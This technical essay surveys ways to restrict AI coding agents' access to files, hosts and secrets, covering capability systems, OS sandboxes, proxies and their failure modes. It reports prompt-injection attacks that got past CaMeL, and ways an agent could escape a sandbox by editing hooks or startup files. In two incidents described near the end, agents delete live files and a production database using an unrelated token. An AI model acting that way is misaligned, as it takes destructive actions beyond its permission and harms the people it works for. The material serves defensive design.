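In *Capsicum*, Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010) added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. They built on file descriptors, the numbers that a Unix kernel gives a program for the files it has opened. A program can keep using an open file through its descriptor or pass the descriptor to another program, but can't invent one. Ordinary descriptors allow too much, since even a read-only descriptor can let a program change the file's permissions. Capsicum therefore wraps each descriptor in a capability with about 60 possible rights. A program can make a new version of a capability with fewer rights, but not with more.

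This would achieve little if the program could still open other files by name, so Capsicum also has a capability mode. A process that enters this mode loses access to shared naming systems, including file paths and network addresses. Every process it starts loses that access too, and none of them can leave the mode. If a process in this mode has a capability for the directory `/lib`, it can open `libc.so.7` there, but the kernel rejects any path that starts at the root of the file system or uses `..` to leave the directory.

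For an agent, this would protect every file outside the project without a rule for each. Protecting `.env` is harder, because it is inside the project and a capability for a directory covers everything below it. The owner would have to move the key elsewhere or grant access to the project's other contents piece by piece, which is more complicated than a rule that allows access to the whole folder except `.env`.

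Watson and colleagues adapted several programs to see how much work it took. For tcpdump, which displays network traffic and has a long history of security flaws, entering capability mode took two lines of code, and a few more stopped it from reading the user's keystrokes. The change also broke host name lookup, because a library tried to open a configuration file after the program could no longer open files by name. The compression program gzip needed 409 extra lines, about 16% of its size, and took about 2.4 milliseconds longer to run, regardless of file size.

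The Chromium browser allowed a comparison with other sandboxes, since it used a different one on each system:

| System | What the sandbox uses | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Access lists | 22,350 |
| Linux | seccomp, which restricts system calls | 11,301 |
| Linux | chroot, which limits the visible file system | 605 |
| macOS | Seatbelt, with rules about paths | 560 |
| Linux | SELinux, with labels on processes and files | 200 |
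| FreeBSD | Capsicum | 100 |

Capsicum needed few lines partly because Chromium was already split into processes that pass descriptors to each other. Fewer lines don't prove that a sandbox is stronger, but Watson and colleagues did find specific gaps in the others. On Windows, for instance, the access lists didn't protect network connections or USB sticks with an older file system. These comparisons describe the sandboxes of 2010, not current ones.

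### SHILL: capabilities for shell scripts

Capsicum works only with programs that have been modified to use it. *SHILL* (Moore, Dimoulas and colleagues, 2014) instead puts capabilities into a language for shell scripts, which is closer to how a coding agent works. A SHILL script can't open a file just by naming it. The caller passes in capabilities, and each function the script offers has a contract stating which capabilities it needs and how it may use them.

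One contract is for a script that marks students' programming homework. It allows the script to read one submission and the tests, create subfolders in a working directory, write to a log of marks, and use the files the compiler needs. The contract includes no network capability, so neither the script nor the student's program can go online, whatever commands they contain.

The capabilities come from a second, very short script that runs with the user's full permissions. This second script can open files by name and pass the capabilities on, but can do little else. If the marking script starts an ordinary program, SHILL runs that program in a sandbox limited to the capabilities it receives.

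The marking script took 78 lines in SHILL, plus 16 for the script that supplied its capabilities, compared with 61 lines in Bash. The longer version kept each student's program away from other students' work. A simpler version, which ran the whole Bash script in one SHILL sandbox, couldn't guarantee that.

Most tasks ran at close to normal speed or up to 21% slower. Three were much slower. One of these, uninstalling a text editor, took 6.6 times as long but still finished in 0.82 seconds, most of it spent starting SHILL's language software. A delay this size would probably matter little for an agent, because the model already takes time to write each command.

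SHILL doesn't entirely remove the confused deputy problem. Ordinary programs in its sandboxes still accept file names as text, so a caller can mislead them about which file to use. Moore and colleagues acknowledge this but note that the damage is limited to what the sandbox's capabilities allow.

### CaMeL: choosing the actions before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep what an agent reads from influencing what it does. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

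1. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a Python program that calls the necessary tools. It doesn't see the contents of any emails, web pages or files.
2. A quarantined model processes those contents, for instance to summarise them, but has no access to privileged tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

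Suppose the user asks an agent to summarize meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. Instructions hidden in the notes can distort the summary, but they can't make the program send another email. But if the program takes the colleague's address from the notes, an attacker can still change the address. CaMeL relies on its policies to catch this.

CaMeL uses the word "capability" differently from Hardy. Its capabilities are information attached to a value, which the system checks against a policy when the program passes the value to a tool. For example, a policy might forbid emailing text derived from private data to anyone who isn't allowed to read that data. This is closer to label tracking than to Hardy's system, where holding a capability is itself the permission and no policy has to interpret it. The nearest CaMeL comes to denying access by withholding a reference is giving the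 quarantined model no tools.

Researchers have tested CaMeL on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of 97 realistic office, banking and travel tasks with prompt injections. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the benchmark for systems in which one agent delegates work to others, and ran 949 task-attack pairs for each model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

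| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any security policies, so their results don't measure what its capabilities add. The improvement came from committing to a program before the agent read untrusted text. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether CaMeL would help it against stronger attacks.

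All the attacks that got past CaMeL in individual agents worked the same way. In one, the coordinating agent copied text from a web page, including an attacker's instructions, into its request to an agent that sends messages. The second agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted. Multi-CaMeL, an extension of CaMeL, sends such text through a separate channel that the receiving agent's privileged model can't access. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

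The protection makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a separate set of 112 professional tasks without attacks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the rate fell by 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two models. A coding agent might lose more, since it often has to read code and error messages before it can decide what to do next.

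Other recent work applies capabilities to delegation between agents. *AGENTCAP* (2026) proposes a system that uses them to authorise agents' actions at runtime. *DelegateGuard* (2026) ties each capability to a purpose and lets an agent pass on only a weaker version. It also proves that a monitor that doesn't check the content or quantity of data can't prevent leaks to a destination that is both permitted and visible to an outsider. A simple capability for a network host has the same limit, because it lets the agent send that host either a report or a key.

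### Revocation and delegation

Critics have long argued that an owner can't take a capability back or control where it goes. Miller and Shapiro write in *Paradigm Regained* that some researchers had even "proven" that capability systems couldn't enforce such restrictions, using an analysis the two consider too limited.

Miller and colleagues answer the first problem by lending access through an intermediary, a method Redell described in 1974. To give an agent temporary access to a file, the owner creates a pair of linked objects, F and R. F passes requests to R, and R passes them to the file. The agent gets only F. When the owner tells R to stop forwarding, the agent still has F but can no longer use it to reach the file. The same is true of any other program the agent has passed F to.

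An agent may keep a secret it read before its access was revoked, so revocation is more useful for limiting future changes to a file than for protecting a key. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's capabilities also carry an expiry date and state whether the agent may pass them on. It also recommends testing what happens when an owner withdraws permission during a long action.

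Miller and colleagues reply to the objection about delegation that, in most capability systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program that it already has a capability to contact. The objection assumes that a program can give one to anyone, as people can with copies of a key. These capability systems also keep capabilities separate from ordinary data, so a program can't write one into a shared text file for a program it can't contact to pick up.

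That reply doesn't cover the API key in `.env`. The key is ordinary data, so an agent that has read it can copy it into any message. A credential proxy holds the key and makes requests on the agent's behalf, so the agent can use the service without being able to copy the key.

These arguments didn't convince everyone. The USENIX Security conference rejected *Capability Myths Demolished*, as Miller (2003) reported in *Notice of New Thread*. A mailing-list post by Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. His complaint is a fair warning about the term "capability-based", since systems described that way don't all have the features that the paper's answers require, but it is a weaker objection to a system that has them.

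### Deciding what to grant

Even simple programs need more files than their users might expect. To run `cat` in a SHILL sandbox, a script has to supply eight capabilities for libraries and configuration files, besides those for the program itself, its input and its output. SHILL can find many of these automatically and collect them in a bundle called a wallet. It also has a debugging mode that grants whatever access a program requests and records it.

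Moore and colleagues still had to fix several omissions in their marking script. The script needed permission to look up files in the submissions folder, the compiler needed a library folder, and another tool needed somewhere to put temporary files. They were writing a script for one known task, while a coding agent may not know which files it needs until it is halfway through.

Watson and colleagues mention a way to grant access when a program needs it. The program asks for a file, and a trusted dialogue box with the user's full permissions lets the user pick one. The program then receives a capability for that file alone. The user has to choose a file anyway, so this doesn't add a separate permission prompt. It would suit an agent that summarises a document, but not one that has to open hundreds of source files. The owner of the second agent would probably grant it the whole project folder,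 including `.env`.

### Software that expects ambient authority

Compilers, package managers and most other tools an agent uses open files by name and assume they have the user's permissions. Watson and colleagues consider the difficulty of adapting such programs the biggest problem with Capsicum and similar approaches. Dividing a program into parts with different permissions can also introduce bugs. Their first sandboxed version of gzip seemed to run faster, but only because they had forgotten to pass the compression setting to the sandbox.

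Hardy writes that some systems that added capabilities to traditional permissions suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. Hardy preferred to build the whole system on capabilities, as in KeyKOS, an operating system Hardy helped develop. According to Hardy, such systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms.

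An owner who needs ordinary programming tools can't easily move to such a system. Capsicum and SHILL are more practical because they let people convert one program or script at a time. Even without converting anything, the owner can apply part of the idea by keeping the key outside the agent's environment. The agent's tools can still open files by name, but none of those names leads to the key.

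## How are rules on files, hosts and secrets enforced?

The operating system can restrict an ordinary program without modifying it. This works most directly for files. Rules about network hosts also require a separate program, and secrets are safest where the agent's processes can't read them.

### Restricting a process and its children

Most current coding agents use Landlock or bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS.

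Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process give up access to files. It needs no administrator rights and has existed since Linux 5.13, according to OpenOxide's *Platform Isolation*, which describes Codex's sandbox code. A small helper program tells the kernel which folders it will still read or write, then starts the shell. The kernel then refuses access to other files for the shell and every program it starts. As Zhong and colleagues note, a process can add restrictions to itself but can't remove any. Codex also sets a kernel flag that stops the process from gaining extra rights by starting a program that normally runs as administrator. The process can't clear that flag either.

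Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that starts a command with its own view of the file system. The view might include the project as a writable folder and the system's libraries as read-only folders. It could leave out the rest of the home directory. The command can't open files outside the view. Bubblewrap sets up the view at launch, so a user who wants to add a folder has to start a new sandbox.

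On a Mac, the harness runs the command through the `sandbox-exec` program with a Seatbelt profile, a set of rules about files, network connections and other behaviour. The profile applies to the command and all its descendant processes, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*.

Suppose the owner has forbidden reading `.env`, and the agent runs `cat .env` on a Mac.

1. The harness starts the shell through `sandbox-exec`, with a profile that denies reading `.env`.
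2. The shell starts `cat`, which inherits the profile.
3. `cat` asks the kernel to open `.env` for reading.
4. The kernel works out which file the name refers to, starting from the current folder and following any symbolic links (files that point to another path). Seatbelt checks the path that results. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* gives the example of `/tmp`, which on a Mac is a link to `/private/tmp`, so a rule has to allow the second path.
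5. The file's ordinary permissions allow the read, because `cat` runs under the owner's account. The profile doesn't, so the kernel returns an error instead of a file descriptor.
6. `cat` reports that the operation is not permitted, and the harness passes the message to the model.

A Python script that tries to open the file gets the same error, because it makes the same request.

On Linux, Bubblewrap can cover a single file with an empty stand-in, so `cat` finds the stand-in at step four and never reaches the real file. Linux's Landlock rules can only grant access, and a grant for a folder covers everything in it. To allow access to the project but not `.env`, the owner would have to grant access to the project's other contents individually, as with Capsicum's directory capabilities.

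*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex on Linux used Landlock to control file access and seccomp to block network calls. In March 2026, a change to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* made bubblewrap the default. Landlock remains as a fallback for machines where bubblewrap can't run, such as some containers. If Landlock can't enforce a mix of permissions within one folder, Codex refuses the command instead of running it with weaker protection.

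The platforms also differ in how they treat new files. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, a beta package that applies these mechanisms to a whole program, blocks writes to certain sensitive files. On a Mac, it checks each write as it happens, so the block covers folders the agent creates during the session. On Linux, it lists the files to block once, at launch. Codex does something similar on Linux when a rule blocks every path ending in `.env`. It searches for matching files before the sandbox starts, down to a depth the user sets. An owner with deeply nested projects would need to set that depth carefully.

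### Letting commands reach named hosts

The kernel is less useful for enforcing rules about host names. A program gives it a numeric address to connect to, and one address can serve thousands of websites, so the kernel can't reliably apply a rule about `github.com`.

Harnesses therefore remove the sandbox's direct network access and run a proxy outside the sandbox to make connections for the programs inside it. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Seatbelt profile that denies everything by default and allows outbound network traffic only to the proxy's port on the same machine.

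When the agent installs a JavaScript package with `npm`, for example, `npm` reads the proxy's address from an environment variable, connects to the proxy and requests `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy puts the name in a standard form, for instance by making it lowercase, and compares it with the owner's lists. If the host is on the allowlist and not on the denylist, the proxy opens the connection and relays the encrypted data in both directions.

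Programs can ignore the environment variable, so the sandbox also has no direct route out, and a program that tries to bypass the proxy can't connect. It is easy to leave a direct route open by mistake. In Codex's older settings, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a user who turns on network access but not the proxy gives commands unrestricted access to the internet.

The same host pattern can cover different hosts in different products. In Codex, `*.example.com` covers subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, while Cursor's *sandbox.json reference* says it covers both. Both products block private addresses by default, because a public name can point to a service on the owner's machine or company network. Codex looks up each permitted name and refuses it if the result is a private address or the lookup fails. OpenAI calls this check best-effort, since the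 name could point to a different address a moment later.

### Why files and hosts need rules together

Let R be the set of files a command can read and H the set of hosts it can contact. The ways it can leak a file directly are the pairs in

R × H

If either set is empty, no such leak is possible, but a coding agent usually needs some of both. An owner who forbids `.env` but leaves the network open removes only one file from R, so the agent can still send login keys from the home directory, or a forgotten copy of the API key, to any host.

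Restricting only the network also fails, but more slowly. An agent that can write anywhere can change a shell startup file, or a script that the version control program Git runs at set moments. That code runs later, outside the sandbox, when the owner opens a terminal or records a change, and it can then reach any host. Anthropic warns that a sandboxed session that can write to Claude Code's settings can add hooks that run without a sandbox the next time the owner starts Claude Code.

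Products try to prevent this by protecting such files even in folders where the agent can otherwise write. Cursor's protected files include Git's scripts and main settings file, the editor's settings, and most of Cursor's own configuration. Codex's default mode makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, along with its own settings folder. This partly meets Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the mechanism. The protection doesn't cover the project's own build scripts, which the agent usually must be able to edit and which the owner may later run outside the sandbox.

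Unix sockets don't clearly fall under file rules or host rules. They look like files, but programs on the same machine use them to exchange data. One socket leads to Docker's background service, which runs with wider permissions than the agent and could become a confused deputy. Codex's proxy has a separate list for sockets that is empty by default, and OpenAI advises owners to use it sparingly.

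### Keeping the token outside

A rule that denies an agent access to a secret also stops the agent from using it, which is a problem if the agent needs the secret to push code to GitHub. A credential proxy solves this by holding the secret and making the request for the agent.

Claude Code on the web works this way. Each session runs on Anthropic's servers in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system.

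1. The user connects a GitHub account. Anthropic stores the credential in encrypted form, outside the virtual machine.
2. The agent runs an ordinary `git push` inside the virtual machine, which holds only a limited credential for access to the repository.
3. The request goes to Anthropic's GitHub proxy.
4. The proxy attaches the real credential and sends the request on to GitHub.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web*, the user's GitHub credentials never enter the virtual machine. An agent that printed every file and environment variable there would find a limited credential but not the user's GitHub token. The agent could still push bad code while the session lasted.

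A credential proxy has to read and change the request, so it can't pass encrypted data along as a host proxy can. Either the tool addresses its request to the proxy, or the sandbox has to trust a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Either way, the owner is trusting the proxy with everything in those requests.

Docker does something similar when a user signs in to Cursor from inside one of its sandboxes. Its proxy intercepts the exchange that delivers the login token, and the host computer keeps the token. Codex's cloud version instead makes secrets available while a setup script installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts. This protects a password for a private package store, but it doesn't help an agent that needs a secret to call a service during its task.

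*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes two proposals for tighter enforcement. MiniScope handles requests for a session without showing the agent a reusable credential. SUDP ties the user's approval to a standard description of one operation. Whoever holds the credentials checks that approval and then carries out the matching operation, so an agent with approval for one payment couldn't use it to make a different one.

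None of this helps if the secret is uploaded with the project. When Claude Code uploads a local project to the cloud from a Mac or Linux machine, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names like `.env`. But if someone has committed a version of the file, the cloud session starts with that version. On Windows, Claude Code also uploads uncommitted changes to any such file that Git tracks.

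### One policy and five tasks

Here is a small policy for a JavaScript project in a folder named `shop`. The more specific path wins where two lines overlap.

```
~/shop                         read and write
~/shop/.env                    no access
system programs and libraries  read and run
registry.npmjs.org             connect
github.com                     connect
GitHub token                   proxy attaches it, for this repository only
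everything else                refuse
```

The third line is there because hardly any program can run without its libraries. Codex has a built-in entry for these paths, `:minimal`. The policy lists no commands, so the agent can run any installed program and any script it writes.

| Task | What happens |
|---|---|
| Fix a bug and run the tests | Works, unless a test needs the real key from `.env` |
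| Search the code for `process.env` | Works. A search through every file gets an error or no text for `.env` |
| Install a package | The download works, but `npm` also wants to write to its cache in the home directory |
| Push a branch to GitHub | Works, and the agent never sees the token |
| Look up an error message on a website | Fails, because the website isn't on the list |

The owner has to do some setup for the tests and the installation. The owner could give the tests a dummy key, which is good practice anyway. For the package cache, the owner could allow one more folder or move the cache. Cursor has a setting that sends the caches of common build tools to a shared temporary folder. A malicious installation script in the package is subject to the same policy, so it can't read `.env` or the login keys in the home directory, but it can still change the project's code.

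An owner could write most of this policy in a single Codex permission profile, which has entries for file paths and hosts. It has no entries for secrets such as tokens, so those need a separate proxy.

### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor compared

The table shows how the three products restricted shell commands on a user's own computer in late 2026. It draws on the makers' documentation, Vaughan's *Codex CLI Sandbox Internals* (2026) for what Codex can read, and a post on the developer blog Arrange Act Assert for Claude Code's reading and retry settings.

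| | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off; the user turns it on | On | On in the recommended mode |
| Reading outside the project | Open unless the user limits it | Open | Open; a stricter mode arrived in October 2026 |
| Writing | Specific folders | Project and temporary folders | Project and temporary folders |
| Hosts | Approved ones | None | Nearly 100 listed ones |
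| On Linux | Bubblewrap | Bubblewrap and seccomp | Landlock, or bubblewrap as a fallback |
| On macOS | Seatbelt | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| After a sandbox failure | May retry outside, depending on a setting | Asks the user or a reviewing model | A model reviews a retry outside |

All three restrict writing more than reading. None of them protects `.env` by default, because the file is inside the project, so the owner has to add a rule. In Cursor's default mode, commands can also read `~/.ssh`, the folder where many developers keep their login keys. Keeping those keys private then depends mostly on the list of allowed hosts, which by default includes large public services such as GitHub and Google.

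Cursor's stricter mode requires the user's approval before the agent reads anything outside the project, unless the user has already listed it. In this mode, sandboxed commands can read only one file in `~/.ssh`, the one that records the identities of known servers. That file holds no login keys.

An owner can restrict Claude Code's hooks and helper programs, as well as its shell commands, by running all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest of these because it has its own kernel. Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't support Windows directly. Codex's sandbox does, but OpenAI describes one of its two Windows modes as a weaker fallback.

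### When a sandboxed command fails

A sandbox often blocks something the agent needs, and how useful the rules are depends on what happens next. Codex first runs the command inside the sandbox. If it needs to go beyond the sandbox's limits, it returns to the usual approval process, according to OpenAI's *Sandbox*. The owner can also set Codex never to ask for approval, and it then does what it can within those limits.

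Cursor uses a small model on its own servers to decide whether to allow a command. The model can open files on the user's computer, for instance to read a script before allowing a command that runs it. Commands that plainly need more access, such as those that write outside the project, skip the sandbox and go straight to the model. If the model blocks a command, the agent can try something else or ask the user.

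Both products rely on someone to judge a command before it reruns outside the sandbox, which is the weakness the sandbox was supposed to avoid. The rerun also gets more access than it needs. If `npm install` fails because a package needs one more host, and the user approves a rerun outside the sandbox, the package's installation script can then contact any host and read `.env`.

Zed, another code editor, offers narrower choices. When prompted, the user can allow access to one host or writing to one path, either for a single action, for the conversation or permanently. Running without the sandbox is a separate option. In the `npm` example, the user would allow the extra host and leave the rule on `.env` in place.

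Organisations can prevent users from running Codex without a sandbox. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* shows settings that allow only the two sandboxed modes. The settings also let Codex write to developers' usual folders, so that fewer commands fail.

A sandbox that fits the work can save the user many decisions. Inventive HQ's *How to manage permissions and sandboxing* cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Part of the drop comes from a mode in which sandboxed commands run without a prompt. Anthropic makes the product, and its figure doesn't measure whether the remaining prompts were the right ones. The figure does suggest that Anthropic's staff could do most of their work inside the sandbox's limits.

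### Asking about paths instead of commands

Landlock and bubblewrap apply rules written in advance, and neither can pause to request permission for a file that nobody expected the agent to need. Zhong and colleagues built an experimental file system, YoloFS, that can request permission in these cases.

In YoloFS, the user gives a file or folder one of five settings: allow, deny, read-only, ask, or ask before writing. A file or folder without its own setting takes that of the nearest folder above it that has one. The settings apply to every shell command, whichever program accesses the file. When a command touches a path marked "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the user the path, the operation and the name of the process. The user can answer for that access only or save the answer as a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies access. Only the user can change the rules,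 and a change takes effect at the next access without a restart.

An approval for a path is also easier to reuse than an approval for an exact command, because it still applies when the agent writes its next command differently. Codex's longest command in the tests was 330 characters, and saving an approval for that exact command is useless because it will never come up again.

Zhong and colleagues measured how often users would have to step in by giving agents 112 routine tasks. Each task was a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting, on a path inside the project, outside it or behind a symbolic link. A program acted as the user, approved everything and chose "don't ask again" whenever it could. YoloFS ran with Claude Code.

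| | Tasks completed | Questions per task, inside project | Outside project | Through links | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 0.7 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions compared with Claude Code alone, without reducing task success. But nearly all the reduction came from inside the project, where YoloFS asked nothing because it could undo any change. Outside the project, asking about paths instead of commands only reduced the average from 1.1 questions to 0.9. Codex, with an ordinary sandbox, asked as few questions overall as YoloFS, but it needed 1.8 tool calls per task compared with 1.1, because it often tried a command in the sandbox, failed and ran it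 again outside. Its questions were also about whole commands, so they gave the user less information to decide with than YoloFS's did.

Repeated approvals for the same path might save more in real tasks, which involve many steps. The tests can't measure how well people answer approval requests, because the simulated user always agreed.

In the second test, 11 routine-looking commands did hidden damage. A code formatter deleted documentation, for example, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Some were readable scripts, and others were compiled programs whose code the agent couldn't simply read. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in 10 cases and asked the user in one. Codex asked about all 11, but its prompt showed only the command, so the user would have had little reason to refuse.

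YoloFS held back the changes, so the original files survived all 11 tasks. After each command, the agent saw a list of the files that had changed. In eight cases it recognised that something was wrong and undid the changes itself, although nobody had told it to look for damage. In the other three it accepted the changes. In one of those, a deployment script copied the source folder elsewhere and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. A user reviewing the changes could still have rejected them.

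The projects in this test had at most 41 lines of code, so an unexpected deletion was easy to spot. In a large project, a build may change thousands of files, and both the agent and the user could miss the one change that matters. YoloFS added little delay even in a test with over 100,000 files, but it runs only on Linux and controls only files. An owner who lets a command read a key under YoloFS still needs a separate limit on where that command can send the key.

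## When do rules on resources fail?

A rule that stops the agent's processes from reading `.env` works however the agent words its commands, but only under certain conditions. Each condition can fail independently of the others, and most of these failures have a known fix.

| Condition | How it fails | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The check recognises the file under any name | The file has another path | Check after the kernel has resolved the name, or label the file itself |
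| The program opens the file that the check approved | The name comes to mean something else in between | Check inside the kernel, at the moment of use |
| Every access passes the check | Another program or a remote service does the work | Limit that service, or the credential the agent presents to it |
| The owner listed the file | Nobody thought of it | Refuse by default, and keep fewer secrets on the machine |
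| The rule stays on | The agent edits its settings, or the user accepts a retry | Keep the settings out of the agent's reach and make exceptions narrow |
| The rule can tell wanted actions from unwanted ones | Both use the same file or host | Check the operation itself, in the command or on the server |

### One file, several names

In September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*. The developer had asked the agent to test some fixes on copies and leave the originals alone. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) explains that the test copy contained 614 Windows folders that pointed to the live files. When the agent cleared out the test copy, it followed those pointers and deleted about 55,550 files instead of the roughly 7,300 it was supposed to delete.

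The story comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, but the mistake is easy to make. A check on the command's text would have found only a path inside the test copy, where the agent was free to delete things. A rule that made the live project read-only would have stopped the deletion if the operating system followed each pointer before applying the rule. The developer had only given the agent an instruction. To enforce a read-only rule, the developer would have needed ordinary file permissions, a container or a virtual machine, because Claude Code's shell sandbox doesn't run directly on Windows.

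Blocking one host name can leave a network service reachable through another. For example, the hosting company Railway has one host name for its programming interface (API) and another for a newer server that connects AI tools to it. Blocking only the first leaves the second open. An allowlist that includes neither blocks both, which is a good reason to prefer allowlists for hosts.

### AppArmor and SELinux

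AppArmor and SELinux, two well-known Linux security systems, identify files differently. AppArmor's rules use paths, while SELinux's use labels, which are short tags stored with each file. To protect `.env` with AppArmor, the owner denies the agent's processes access to that path. With SELinux, the owner gives the file a special label and doesn't grant those processes access to anything with that label.

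| What happens | Path rule (AppArmor) | Label rule (SELinux) |
|---|---|---|
| The file has a second name, called a hard link | Covers the second name only if the rule matches it | Still applies |
| The owner renames the file `old.env` | No longer applies | Still applies |
| An editor saves by writing a new file and giving it the old name | Still applies | Depends on the label that the new file gets |
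| A backup program copies the file to another folder | Doesn't cover the copy | Usually doesn't cover the copy, which takes the new folder's label |
| Another project arrives with its own `.env` | Applies if the rule has a suitable wildcard | Applies only after something labels the file |

A path rule seems the better choice for `.env`, because editors replace files all the time, while most developers rarely create hard links. AppArmor also limits the hard links that the programs it confines can create. Labels suit documents that people often rename or move. They still depend on paths, because SELinux's tools assign the initial labels by matching path patterns, and a mistake in a pattern produces a wrong label.

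According to the AppArmor project, the main difference between AppArmor and SELinux is that an AppArmor policy describes what one application may do, while SELinux aims at a consistent model of the whole system. The project considers the contrast between "path-based" and "label-based" a simplification. AppArmor's approach is closer to what an agent's owner needs, since the owner wants to restrict one program and whatever it starts.

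### The gap between check and use

Even a check that resolves names correctly can approve one file and let the program open another. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes this problem in Janus, a sandbox for Unix programs that kept its rules in an ordinary program outside the kernel. When a restricted program asked to open a file, a small kernel module paused the program while Janus looked up the file and checked it against the rules. If Janus allowed the request, the kernel looked up the name again and opened whatever it found, which could by then be a different file.

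Let f(n, t) be the file that the name n refers to at time t. The check protects the file only if

f(n, t_check) = f(n, t_use)

If another process changes a link or moves a folder after the first lookup and before the second, the two lookups can find different files. Garfinkel describes three attempts to prevent this by restricting symbolic links. Each missed some cases, partly because any folder along a path can itself be a link.

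Janus also kept its own record of each network connection's type, and that record could come to differ from the kernel's. Experienced programmers wrote the code, yet nobody noticed the mistake until a rewrite several years later. A harness that tries to predict how the shell will interpret a command runs a similar risk.

Garfinkel recommends leaving as much of this work as possible to the kernel. Moving file name resolution into the kernel module made the Janus program several hundred lines shorter. The module also copied each request into protected memory before the check, so no other process could alter it afterwards. Another option is a proxy that opens files on the sandboxed program's behalf. Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (2007) demonstrated gaps of this kind in three other tools and favoured building the checks into the kernel, as SELinux does.

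AppArmor, Landlock and Seatbelt also check inside the kernel, so the gap is a smaller problem for today's sandboxes than for hooks and other harness checks, which finish before the command starts.

Gaps last longer when a product prepares its rules in advance, as Anthropic's sandbox runtime does on Linux. Those rules don't cover the settings and scripts of a repository that the agent downloads later in the session. Anthropic advises users to review anything an unattended session created.

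A rule can also fail between the approval of an action and its effect. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that is allowed to buy one item and passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Both purchases pass their checks, and the owner ends up with two items. To prevent this, the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve it in a single step. Zhou and Zhang also describe ZTAC, which identifies an action's target before deciding whether to allow the action, then checks at the moment of use that the action reaches the same target.

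### Programs that act for the agent

A sandbox restricts the processes that the agent starts, but the agent can also ask a program outside the sandbox to act for it. Garfinkel mentions a background service that looks up user accounts for other programs. An owner who lets a sandboxed program contact this service may unintentionally give that program access to sensitive parts of the system.

Databases are a more common case for coding agents. If the owner makes the folder that holds a database's files read-only for the agent, the agent can still send the database a request to delete a table. The database then changes the files using its own permissions, so the rule on the folder never applies. The owner could prevent this by giving the agent a database account that can only read, which would work whichever program sent the request.

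Many agents also use MCP servers, extension programs named after the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. According to Anthropic, these servers run outside Claude Code's shell sandbox, so one that can read files could open a file that the sandbox stops `cat` from reading.

None of these local measures protects an object on someone else's computer. When an agent calls a remote API, the operating system can identify the machine being contacted but not the action requested.

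### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental businesses, lost its production database this way on 24 April 2026. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account:

1. Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.
2. It ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from Railway.
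3. It looked for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway's API a single request, which deleted the production database. The volume's backups went too, because Railway stored them on the same volume. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. Customers arrived the next morning to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were.

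Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent used a token stored on the user's machine to delete a production volume, and that the API carried out the request immediately. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reports in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*.

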